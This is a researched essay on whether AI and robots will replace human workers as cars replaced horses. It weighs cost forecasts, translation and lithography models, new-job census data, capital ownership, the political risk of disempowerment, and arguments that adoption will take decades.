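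His last example is his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions people used to ask him had disappeared, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. Horses had two decades, and Jones expects people to have much less time.

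People at Anthropic asked more than seven times as many questions once answers were instant and easy to get, just as cheap canal transport led people to ship far more freight. Horses got much of the extra work on the canals, but at Anthropic it went to Claude, as it went to machines in Brynjolfsson and McAfee's account of transport after the car.

This example is good evidence that people can lose a task within months, but weak evidence about employment. Answering questions was only part of Jones's job, and he still had the job afterwards. The example also comes from an AI company whose staff were unusually ready to use the tool.

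### When the translator is no longer needed

The human work in a task can shrink for years without many job losses and then vanish. Infante explains how in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?*, using a model of a firm that translates non-fiction books. A translator earning $60 an hour needs 300 hours for a book of 5,000 sentences, so the book costs $18,000. The firm can instead have a machine translate the book for almost nothing and pay a translator to check it, which takes 100 hours plus the time to redo any wrong sentences. Or it can publish the machine's version unchecked, but then each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost future business. The firm chooses the cheapest option.

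If redoing a sentence takes as long as translating it from scratch, the costs per book work out as follows.

| Sentences the machine gets right | Translator alone | Machine, with a translator checking | Machine alone | Translator's hours under the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $18,000 | $24,000 | $250,000 | 300 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
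| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |

Below roughly 35% accuracy, the machine is useless to the translator because correcting its output takes longer than translating from scratch. Above that, it saves the translator more and more time as accuracy improves. Somewhere past 97%, checking the output costs more than leaving the remaining errors in, and the translator's hours fall from 109 to zero.

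Better machines can increase employment before that last threshold, but not after it. While a translator still checks the work, better machines make books cheaper to translate, and publishers may order more of them. At 90% accuracy each book takes 130 hours instead of 300, so the firm needs more translators than before if it sells more than about 2.3 times as many books. Infante thinks this happened to programmers after the invention of the compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions. Each programmer got far more done, and demand for programmers rose sharply. Once the firm stops checking translations, extra orders no longer create work for translators, because each book takes them zero hours.

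American corn farms passed through the same two stages, first with the Fordson and then with the row-crop tractors that followed it.

Infante calls the $50 cost per mistake arbitrary. At $10, the firm would drop the translator at about 81% accuracy, and at $500 it would wait until 99.8%. He also concedes that real work mixes easy and hard tasks, which would make the drop less sudden. In driving, errors are very expensive. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was completing demonstration routes in 2010 but took about fifteen years to remove the person who supervised the car. It could then grow quickly, and RethinkX's *When will the disruption of labor occur* (2026) puts it at about 500,000 paid rides a week in early 2026, ten times as many as two years earlier.

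Infante estimates when other work will reach this point by using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on how long a task AI can complete. Extending the trend suggests that by the early to mid 2030s, AI will do much knowledge work lasting several hours with 99% reliability. He has little confidence in this date. He guesses that the whole transformation will take 15 years, but says that neither 10 nor 30 would shock him.

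### RethinkX puts dates on it

RethinkX applies the S-curve to human workers most directly, and its forecasts are much more confident. In *This time, we are the horses*, Seba, Dorr and Libby note that horses provided 95% of private vehicle-miles in the United States in 1907 and less than 20% in 1922. They argue that whenever a technology has cut costs at least tenfold, it has displaced the old one, and they expect humanoid robots to displace human labour in the same way.

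The forecast rests on a cost calculation in *Near-zero cost labor*, by Seba, Dorr and Libby. A robot costs at most $200,000 over its lifetime, and perhaps under $40,000. It works about 7,000 hours a year, or 19 hours a day, and its owner replaces it after three years. That gives roughly 20,000 hours of work at $2 to $10 an hour. Seba, Dorr and Libby assume that this cost falls tenfold every eight years, or about 25% a year. Starting from $10 in 2025, an hour of robot work costs $1 in 2033 and 10 cents in 2041, slightly ahead of their published forecasts of under $1 before 2035 and under 10 cents before 2045.

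For about a decade, they say, robots will mostly do work that employers can't find people for, and will seem to help existing workers. They expect robots to do as much work as people by the end of the 2030s, and unemployment to become a serious problem at about that time. In *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics*, Dorr writes that by 2045 there will be almost nothing a person can do that a machine can't do better for a tiny fraction of the cost.

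The estimate depends heavily on how many hours a robot works. If an employer has only 2,000 hours of work a year for a robot, the range becomes about $7 to $33 an hour. The calculation also treats an hour of robot work as equal to an hour of human work, although Seba and colleagues expect early robots to be slower and less competent. The tenfold fall every eight years is their own rough estimate. As support, RethinkX cites one large manufacturer whose average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. That is much faster than they assume, but an average price also drops when a company sells more of its smaller models.

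RethinkX expects adoption to take 15 to 20 years, as it did for cars. Tractors took about twice as long to go from 10% to 90% of farm power. Studies at the time found little difference in cost between tractors and horses, so tractors did not need a tenfold advantage to replace horses. Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060, according to Fortune (2026), which implies a slower spread than the billion or more that RethinkX expects within two decades.

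### What the argument depends on

Nearly all of this case depends on the premise that AI and robots will become better and cheaper than people in nearly every role. Leontief derived that premise from the idea that work consists of following instructions. Infante treats it as a question of error rates, and RethinkX extrapolates it from costs.

RethinkX argues that retraining worked in the past because each machine could do only some tasks, which left others for people. If machines can learn the new tasks as well, workers will have no tasks left to move into. Dorr thinks working alongside machines won't help for long either. For some years a strong chess player with a computer could beat the computer alone, but by 2015 the chess program Stockfish always won against such pairs.

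The argument also depends on people being unable to keep their jobs by accepting less pay. Dorr gives the example of a robot that costs $10,000 and works 22 hours a day for five years, which comes to 25 cents an hour. Few people could live on that unless the same machines made the cost of living fall nearly as far.

The advocates disagree most about customers who prefer to be served by a person. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this preference the strongest reason human labour won't disappear soon, and give teachers, coaches and regulars at a favourite bar as examples. Dorr accepts that some such jobs will survive, and notes that the top few dozen chess players now earn more than they did before computers beat them. He doubts there could ever be enough of these jobs for the world's four billion workers.

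Jones and RethinkX also assume that replacement will be fast, because they warn that people will have little time to prepare. Leontief's argument would hold equally well if replacement took a century.

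## The case that people are not like horses

Leontief did not think his own analogy was exact, and wrote in 1979 that human beings are not horses because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee complained in 2015 that he had "missed a number of important differences". This is only partly fair, because their list included voting, which he had already named, and owning capital, which his Iowa farm example depended on. The difference they rated highest, that customers sometimes want a person to serve them, does not appear in his 1979 article.

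These differences support two separate claims. People's ability to learn and customers' liking for human company are reasons to expect people to keep jobs. Votes and property are reasons to think people could live well without jobs. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

### Services that people want from people

People watch plays and football matches partly to see other people do something difficult, so a machine that did it better wouldn't replace them. Tabarrok adds an argument, based on Baumol's cost disease, that applies even where customers don't care who does the work. When some industries become more productive, pay rises across the economy. A haircut takes as long as it ever did, so the barber's higher pay raises its price. Over time, spending shifts towards whatever machines have improved least. Tabarrok notes that Google has saved office workers a great deal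 of time, but people spend little of that gain on Google and much of it on restaurants and healthcare.

Albrecht notes that most American consumer spending went to physical goods in 1929, while about two thirds now goes to services, which pay workers a larger share of their value added. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of this kind of shift to rising incomes rather than changing prices. If spending follows income more than prices, an AI boom could send more of it to nurses and restaurant staff instead of drawing it away from people and toward cheap AI.

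For most of this period, though, families paid teachers and nurses because no machine could do the work, so the spending figures can't show how many would still choose a person if a machine could do the job. There is less evidence on that preference. Albrecht cites an experiment in which learning that others could not have an artwork raised its value to buyers by 44% if a person made it and 21% if AI did. But buyers may care less about who does other work, such as processing their insurance claims.

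Even a weak preference could matter a lot, though. The economist Philip Trammell shows how in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), using an equation for a consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods each person consumes, and L is the quantity of services they want from a person. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this consumer could live quite happily without the services. Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people available to provide services is limited, while K grows. Prices reflect the value of the last unit, so spending on each kind is its quantity times that value. Human services receive 9% of spending when each person has 1 unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have 5, and 99% when they have 10. The share rises because an additional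 machine-made good becomes worth almost nothing, while an evening with a human musician is worth as much as before.

Horses kept a small niche like this in racing and riding. It has grown since 1960 as Americans have become richer, which fits Albrecht's point about income. But by the USDA's 1999 count, there was only about one horse or other equine for every fifty Americans, down from one for every three in 1910. A human niche of the same relative size would exclude most workers.

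Trammell also doesn't expect the human niche to grow as his equation suggests. The equation treats everything machines make as one product that people tire of, but he thinks inventors will keep adding new products. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today because rivals kept introducing other drinks, even though many people still prefer it. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same equation to predict that songs would eventually take up nearly all spending, since people would tire of more horses, cheese and yurts. That prediction would have been wrong because people went on to invent new products such as cars and smartphones.

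Human services also take up the customer's time, which doesn't grow. Trammell jokes that few people would ride a slow, bumpy horse across town even if a company called Neighmo offered the trip free. Similarly, a free concert by human performers could lose its audience if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough. Rich people could also spend on other scarce things, such as beachfront land, or legal and military contests where success depends on having more than a rival.

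Recent American history gives some support to his view that inventions will keep outweighing people's preference for human work. Trammell cites the economist Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods. Yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because new uses for capital outweighed that preference.

Trammell's conclusion is about labour's share, and he leaves open whether pay would rise or fall in absolute terms. Tabarrok thinks the bias towards human-made things helps wages, but he expects people to stay valuable even without it. He would worry about a future in which people live mostly in virtual worlds and spend their money on status goods that only AI can make.

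### A person somewhere in the supply chain

Albrecht uses Leontief's own input–output method to work out what it would take for demand for human labour to reach zero. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the farmer, the lorry driver and the people who built the lorry. Albrecht calls the total "embodied" labour. Demand for human work disappears only if no purchase anywhere contains any embodied labour.

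His essay condenses a working paper. *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics, where he is chief economist, describes the paper as "mostly basic accounting". The accounting covers people's total spending, the share that goes to activities using human labour, and the amount of labour in those activities. For AI to replace workers as a whole the way cars replaced horses, customers would have to keep spending the money they save when AI does a job more cheaply on things that involve no human labour.

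Albrecht tests this with a deliberately grim example. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy and leaves no human labour there at all. Suppose the other 15% of spending goes on things like elder care, surgery and live performance, in which labour makes up at least 30% of the cost. Labour's share of all spending is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%

The arithmetic is right, but the 15% and 30% are illustrations, not estimates, so 4.5% is a floor only for someone who accepts both. With 5% and 10%, the floor would be 0.5%.

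The bigger problem is that Albrecht's definition requires a fall to zero, which even horses never reached. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society as AI spreads, reports that labour's share of American GDP stayed around 60% for over a century. A fall from 60% to 4.5% would be a drop of more than 92%, larger than the 89% fall in farm horses and mules.

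Albrecht correctly answers that a smaller share of a much larger economy can still provide a good living. For total pay to stay the same while labour's share falls from 60% to 4.5%, the economy has to grow about thirteenfold, which takes roughly 88 years at 3% annual growth and 27 years at 10%. If AI took over 85% of the economy within fifteen years, as the faster forecasts imply, growth would have to average about 19% a year to keep total pay the same.

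*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) turns the same question into a race between growth rates. In its model, as automation nears completion, the growth rate of total pay is approximately

θρₐ + ρₕ − ρᵦ

Here ρᵦ is the rate at which the set of tasks that need a person shrinks, θρₐ is the rate at which better tools make people more productive in the tasks that remain, and ρₕ is the contribution of everything else they work with, such as capital. Suppose the tools add 6% a year and the rest adds 5%. If the human tasks shrink by 10% a year, total pay still grows by 1% a year. If they shrink by 15%, total pay falls by 4% a year. In Albrecht's example, the shrinking has stopped at 15% of spending, but the model doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

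Albrecht has evidence that automation hasn't emptied industries of workers so far. The American industries that buy the most software relative to their size pay 67% of their value added to workers, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because industries full of highly paid office staff buy a lot of software for them to use. The figures also describe software that helped staff do their jobs, so they can't show what happens once software does the jobs itself.

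Albrecht's example from the economist Bessen seems more useful. Power looms cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment rose for decades. Then demand levelled off, and further automation reduced employment. Steel and cars followed the same path. Albrecht thinks the question for each industry is which phase it has reached.

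He also argues that employers will keep a person in some jobs however cheap AI becomes, because one mistake in surgery or aviation costs more than any saving. But in Infante's model of translation work, making mistakes costlier only delayed when the firm dropped the translator.

Economic models predict moderate outcomes as well as extreme ones. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), AI learns from workers and displaces them if they and their employer can't agree new terms. Fitted to American data, the model predicts a threefold rise in productivity and a 23% fall in employment, with half of that fall within five years. Most employment would remain, but the losses would be a disaster for the people affected. A model in *AI and Scale* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives more support to Albrecht's view.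 It covers computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and projects that firms employing 60% of American workers will have adopted it by 2035. Labour's share falls at first and then recovers. Early on, firms can easily replace workers with AI, so as AI gets cheaper, it takes a growing share of their spending. Later, the remaining work is harder to automate, so as AI gets cheaper, a growing share goes to workers. However, computer vision is a narrow technology, and the argument that people would be replaced as horses were depends on a general one.

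Albrecht grants that a perfect substitute would displace people, but in an interview with Seufert, *AI’s impact on the labor market (with Brian Albrecht)*, he called the horse outcome "an edge case" and said that labour's share of income has been basically the same for centuries. That is no longer quite right for the United States, where the share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s, according to *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026).

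### Jobs that did not exist before

Another difference is that people move into kinds of work nobody did before. The economist David Autor and his co-authors measure this with a list of job titles that the US Census Bureau keeps for its clerks. People describe their jobs in their own words, and the clerks match each answer to one of tens of thousands of titles. When an answer that fits none of them keeps turning up, managers may add a title. The bureau added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. The Wright brothers each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in 1900 and as aeroplane inventor in 1910.

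*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the list and estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the bureau had added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

The widely quoted 60% is probably too high. The bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so the 2024 paper assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5% of its workers counted as doing new work. For the 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023 to match individual workers to titles, and found that 18.3% had titles introduced since 1970. The older method gives about one in three. The error should be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which have had longer to attract workers, so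 the true share of workers in titles introduced since 1940 may still be large.

In the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues also examine which inventions create new work by matching the text of American patents to occupations. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembles what beauty workers provide, so it counts as adding to their work. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat resembles the tasks of laundry workers, so it counts as automating theirs. New job titles appeared in occupations where patents that add to work were common. Automation patents did not bring new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. The damage from automation seems to have grown over the past four decades while the gains from patents that add to work have not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

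New work doesn't necessarily go to the people whose old work has disappeared. Younger and more educated workers get more than their share of it. Among traceable workers who had established job titles in 1940, only 7.2% had a newly created title in 1950. New work also pays better mainly while it is new. Workers with titles from 2000 to 2018 earn about 5% more than similar workers with older titles, but workers with titles from the 1970s earn no premium. An economy therefore has to keep creating new kinds of work to keep supporting wages.

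Horses gained new jobs too, such as towing canal barges and pulling steam fire engines. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* warns against relying on new work to keep people employed, because a general substitute eventually took horses' new jobs as well as their old ones.

But all of those jobs were forms of pulling, so one machine that could pull anywhere ended them together. Human jobs have much less in common. A sommelier and a wind-turbine technician share hardly any skills, but each had to learn a job that was new at the time. This suggests that the human equivalent of pulling is learning new work. If AI can learn a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person, inventing more jobs will not help people much. If it can't, the census record is a good guide to what will happen. We cannot tell from the record which is true, because no machine before 2018 could pick up an unfamiliar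 job the way a new employee does.

Autor and colleagues acknowledge that machines could take over more and more tasks until labour's share reaches zero, and they compare this possibility to Leontief's argument about horses. New work prevents this outcome only if it requires human workers.

### Living without wages

Even if these defences fail, people can own the machines that replace them, which horses could not. The income from a tractor went to the farmer who owned it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, directly or through institutions such as pension funds, so they could choose to share its income with those who lose their wages.

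Their model for this is Alaska. The state has paid part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund since 1976, after voters approved the necessary constitutional amendment by two to one. Each October, the fund pays a dividend to every eligible resident. In 2014 it was $1,884, or about $36 a week. The dividend shows that such a scheme can work, but it is far from replacing a wage.

The other difficulty is that wealth is unevenly distributed now. Unlike horses, people can own capital, but that does little for a worker who owns almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth, and a Credit Suisse figure that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. If all income came from capital and went to its owners, the poorer half would receive about 5% of national income,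 a tenth of an equal share. The economy would have to grow tenfold before their average income matched today's national average.

Most people would therefore depend on politics to get a share. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that voters and their representatives already set minimum wages and decide whether companies such as Uber may operate, and could restrict technologies that destroy jobs. They add that people, unlike horses, could revolt if governments ignored them, as some did in Greece over austerity.

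In 1979, Leontief wanted governments to shorten the working week again and make up the lost pay by expanding Social Security, unemployment insurance and similar schemes. Some European countries already paid supplementary benefits to people on short hours. He opposed holding back labour-saving machines because he thought this would do more harm than the unemployment they caused. Albrecht similarly told Seufert that most current proposals he has seen, such as taxing or banning data centres, would discourage progress instead of helping people who lose their jobs.

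### Whether votes would still count

Kulveit and colleagues think these political remedies may depend on influence that people would already have lost. They argue that governments and markets serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments need taxpayers and companies need staff and customers with wages to spend. This second source of influence is easy to overlook, they write, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

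If AI did nearly all the work, strikes would lose their force because employers could use AI instead. A state that got most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies that gained from replacing people could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, making them harder to tax or slow down. Revolt would also become less of a threat. Even brutal past regimes relied on people to run them, and they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could remove this limit on governments.

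They distinguish two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich in absolute terms through their savings or a basic income, so they could live well materially without a job, but they lose their say over what the economy is for. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This resembles what happened to horses whose feed cost more than their work was worth.

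This is a theoretical argument, and existing societies offer some evidence against it. Retired people keep their votes and pensions although no employer needs their work. Alaskans voted themselves a dividend from oil that would be there whether or not they had jobs. But both groups live in countries that depend on the labour of most adults, so neither case shows how a government would treat citizens if it needed almost none of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one because they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

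Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect people's votes, and their willingness to revolt, to matter more as income from work falls, while Kulveit and colleagues expect both to matter less. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a dividend like Alaska's would be easiest to win while employers and governments still need people's work.

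## The case that replacement would take decades

If people could most easily win a share of AI's income while employers still need their work, it matters how long that need will last. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to last a long time, largely regardless of how good AI becomes. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely and could change the economy as much as electricity did, but they argue that the change would take decades even if progress in AI research became arbitrarily fast.

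### From a capable model to a changed workplace

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the transcript of a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan describes four stages of AI development and adoption. First, developers improve the models. Second, companies build products on them, such as agents that write and test software. Third, early users work out how to use the products well. Fourth, organisations rearrange themselves around what the products can do, which Narayanan calls adaptation. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has not really begun, even in software engineering.

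The earlier stages can be slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took over two decades because companies could safely move them into harder traffic only gradually, as the cars got better. Much of what firms know is unwritten, so developers may have to adapt an AI system to each firm separately. Privacy rules also limit how much firms can share with AI companies.

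Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can hurt people. Epic, a hospital-software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that came too late to warn the doctor.

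Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The researchers attribute this largely to safety concerns, but an agency would also have little reason to switch if a newer method predicted no better.

### What a newcomer needs around it

The management scholars Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (not Narayanan's co-author) offer a more general explanation of delay in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016). They dispute the standard picture, in which a technology takes over once its performance passes the incumbent's. Buyers care about how well a technology works in use, which also depends on other things, such as whether the driver of an electric car has somewhere to charge it.

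In their account, the pace of replacement depends on whether the new technology needs supporting parts that don't yet exist and whether the old technology can still improve. Replacement is fast when the parts are ready and the old technology has reached its limits, as when inkjet printers replaced dot-matrix ones. It is slowest when the parts are missing and the old technology is still improving.

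Adner and Kapoor tested this on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating, called a resist. Ten new generations went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer patterns than the market leader, and chip makers knew this and wanted the improvement. If adoption depended on performance alone, all ten should have taken over quickly.

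To judge whether supporting parts were missing, they counted trade-journal articles about mask and resist problems for each generation. To judge whether the incumbent could improve, they measured how much finer its patterns became after the newcomer went on sale. They also interviewed 32 industry experts. The table gives the years from each newcomer's first sale until it outsold the previous leader.

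| Newcomer's supporting parts | Incumbent | Name of the regime | Predicted pace | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Near its limits | Creative destruction | Fastest | Contact to proximity, 2 years; proximity to projection, 2; projection to G-line, 5; DUV 193 to DUV 193 immersion, 4 |
| Ready | Still improving | Robust coexistence | Intermediate | G-line to I-line, 7 years |
| Missing | Near its limits | Resilience illusion | Slow, then sudden | Projection to E-beam, never; projection to X-ray, never |
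| Missing | Still improving | Robust resilience | Slowest | I-line to DUV 248, 11 years; DUV 248 to DUV 193, 11; DUV 193 to DUV 157, never |

DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, and the number after it is the wavelength of the light in nanometres (billionths of a metre). The finest detail a machine can print is

resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA is a property of the lens that increases with its size, and k₁ depends mainly on the mask and resist. A smaller result is better.

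The I-line machines used 365-nanometre light, so moving to 248 nanometres should have made patterns about 32% finer, other things equal. DUV 248 went on sale in 1988, but existing resists didn't absorb enough of the new light. Research on a suitable resist peaked in 1994, and sales took off only as the problem eased. Meanwhile, a new masking technique lowered the I-line's resolution limit from 500 nanometres to 350, a 30% improvement that almost matched what the new wavelength offered.

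Problems with a new technology can lead to improvements in the old one. In 1991 the semiconductor industry expected DUV 248 lithography to reach its limit at 250 nanometres. When resist problems delayed its successor, firms moved research money back to DUV 248, which reached 130 nanometres in 2001.

The order of the results fits the predictions, but this is a small test in a single industry. The "slow, then sudden" prediction did not strictly come true, because E-beam and X-ray machines were never widely adopted, and a different new technology, the G-line, overtook projection machines in five years. Adner and Kapoor count this as evidence that projection's lead had been fragile, which seems a generous reading.

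Fast replacement could also be why some incumbents improved so little, rather than the result, because firms have little reason to keep improving a machine that has already lost its customers. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that they measured only actual improvement. They answer that the experts agreed about the machines' limits, and some of those limits were physical. Contact and proximity machines, for example, had no lens to enlarge.

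The test's main gap for AI is that it covers only technical parts. Adner and Kapoor say that rules, standards and institutions also matter, but they deliberately left them out. These omitted factors are much of what Narayanan and his co-author expect to slow AI.

Workers fit the model of an improving incumbent better than horses did, because they can use the technology that competes with them. Narayanan describes a race between people using AI and AI working alone. Something similar happened in lithography, where lens research for DUV 157 also improved the competing DUV 193 machines. But an incumbent's improvement delays replacement only if it continues. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor concede that it did not continue in chess, but they think few other kinds of work reward speed so heavily.

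### Steamships, coal and cars

Large replacements have often taken most of a century. Nakicenovic compared several in the United States using the Fisher–Pry model.

| Replacement | Reached 1% | Reached half | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, wind, water and animal power by coal, oil, gas and other modern sources | 1820s | Shortly before 1900 | About 80 |
| Sailing ships by steamships (share of tonnage) | 1819 | 1880s | About 65 |
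| Wooden ships by metal ships (share of tonnage) | About 1850 | 1910 | About 60 |
| Horses by cars on the roads | Shortly after 1900 | 1917 | About 16 |

Steamships passed 90% of tonnage only in the 1920s, about a century after they reached 1%. The first ones carried both engines and sails. Steam spread as ships grew larger and the iron and steel industries expanded, so its adoption depended on much more than a good engine. Sailing ships also kept improving, which Adner and Kapoor cite as an example of an old technology responding to a threat.

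Cars needed fewer changes around them. Road builders had begun surfacing roads when horses still made up nearly all the traffic, and railways already handled long journeys. Nakicenovic finds that surfacing the roads took more than 75 years, about as long as the changes in shipping and energy. Owners also replaced vehicles often. In 1941 the average American car was five and a half years old.

Parts that fitted into an existing car spread faster still. Four-wheel brakes went from just over 1% of new cars in 1923 to 90% in 1927, though older cars without them stayed on the road for some years. New technologies spread faster when they could use more of the surrounding system unchanged. Tractors spread more slowly than cars, partly because early models couldn't do much of the work on corn farms.

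These durations come from replacements that succeeded, so they exclude technologies like DUV 157 that never took over. They also measure only how long a replacement took once it had started, so they can't be used to predict whether AI will replace workers at all.

### Factories after electricity

An organisation can install a new technology long before it benefits much from it, as happened with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor take this example from Paul A. David, who studied why the benefits took so long to arrive. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories had electric power, but it had done little to raise measured productivity.

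In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came once they realised they could take electric power wherever they needed it, which let them lay out the building around the production line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers and give those workers more autonomy.

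This is a good parallel for a company that gives its staff an AI tool and otherwise carries on as before. It is weaker as a forecast for the whole economy, because a new company has no old layout to rearrange. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, mention investors who buy dental practices and accounting firms to rebuild them around AI, though they say this may turn out to be hype. Still, people could have built new factories at any time during those forty years, so part of the delay must have come from working out the right design, and that would slow new firms too.

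### AI runs on networks that already exist

The obvious reply is that AI is more like the car than the steamship. It is software that people use through phones, computers and internet connections they already have, and more than a billion people use it. An office can start using a new model the day it is released.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many people can have access to a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. It had spread faster than personal computers, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. But a computer cost far more to try, and its owners may have used it for many more hours.

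Those figures are too old to describe current use, at least among programmers. The blog post *state of ai coding july 2026* (2026) reports that 95% of engineers surveyed by the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* used AI tools every week, and three quarters used them for at least half of their work. The newsletter's readers may well be keener on new tools than most engineers, but the increase since 2024 is too large for that to explain all of it.

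AI could also help install itself, which neither the steam engine nor the electric motor could do. Much of the work of fitting AI into a company is software work, such as connecting it to existing systems. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't eventually do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. A developer could pay people to be recorded doing a task, then train the next model on the recordings.

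Recordings of people at work are a serious challenge to the claim that AI must learn each firm's habits separately. Each factory owner had to reorganise a particular building, whereas a model that learns a common task from a few hundred people can do it for every customer. Recordings would take time to collect, and they would help less with knowledge that belongs to one firm or with work that needs a licensed person to take responsibility.

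Narayanan accepts that a sharp break could invalidate his forecast, for example if AI began building much better versions of itself. He thinks even this wouldn't remove delays outside the laboratory. New medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, and more computing power doesn't make patients respond sooner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November, taking the prospect of self-improving AI seriously but expecting people and organisations to set the pace of change.

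### Having the tool and handing over the job

Software engineering is the best test of this case, because AI is good at it and few regulations restrict its use there. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote about eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases.

They explain the gap by dividing the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has sped up the writing, which Narayanan puts at about a third of the work. Suppose writing takes a share s of the time and becomes eight times as fast. Total output then rises by a factor of

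1 / (1 − s + s/8)

If writing takes up a third of a team's time, output rises by about 41%. The observed 30% increase implies that writing took about 26% of the time. Even if writing became instant, a team that had spent a third of its time on it could produce only 50% more.

The calculation assumes that eight times as many lines means writing eight times as fast, which is doubtful because AI may produce longer code for the same result. It also assumes that deciding and delivering take as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those steps to keep taking as long, because someone has to understand the software well enough to be accountable for it. Logged sessions with current agents give this view some support. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the versions programmers saved, although the programmers had volunteered and may not be typical.

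If AI became reliable enough that customers accepted its work without a person's approval, the limit would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that law and professional norms could still require someone to be responsible. That is possible, but the delay would then be partly a political choice.

Few companies seem to have handed whole jobs over to AI so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world. Only 2% had made large staff cuts because of AI they had already put in place, while 21% had made them because of what they expected AI to do. New York asks companies that file notices of mass layoffs whether technology was a cause. In the question's first full year, more than 160 companies filed and none said yes. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, and its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

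The New York figures leave out companies that use AI instead of hiring, and they probably miss other cases because companies may prefer not to blame AI on an official form. But they are consistent with the survey, and together with the figures on programmers they suggest that AI is spreading quickly as a tool and much more slowly as a replacement for whole jobs. Companies can add the tool to the way they already work, much as cars could use existing roads, but replacing a whole job seems to require reorganizing the work, which is more like rebuilding a factory.

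### How slow is "decades"?

The two sides disagree much less about timing than about whether people will have jobs at the end. Narayanan expects work to look fundamentally different "a couple of decades from now", and RethinkX expects adoption to take 15 to 20 years.

A replacement that takes decades nationally can still be sudden for particular workers, as it was for those in the coach trade between Liverpool and Manchester when the railway opened.

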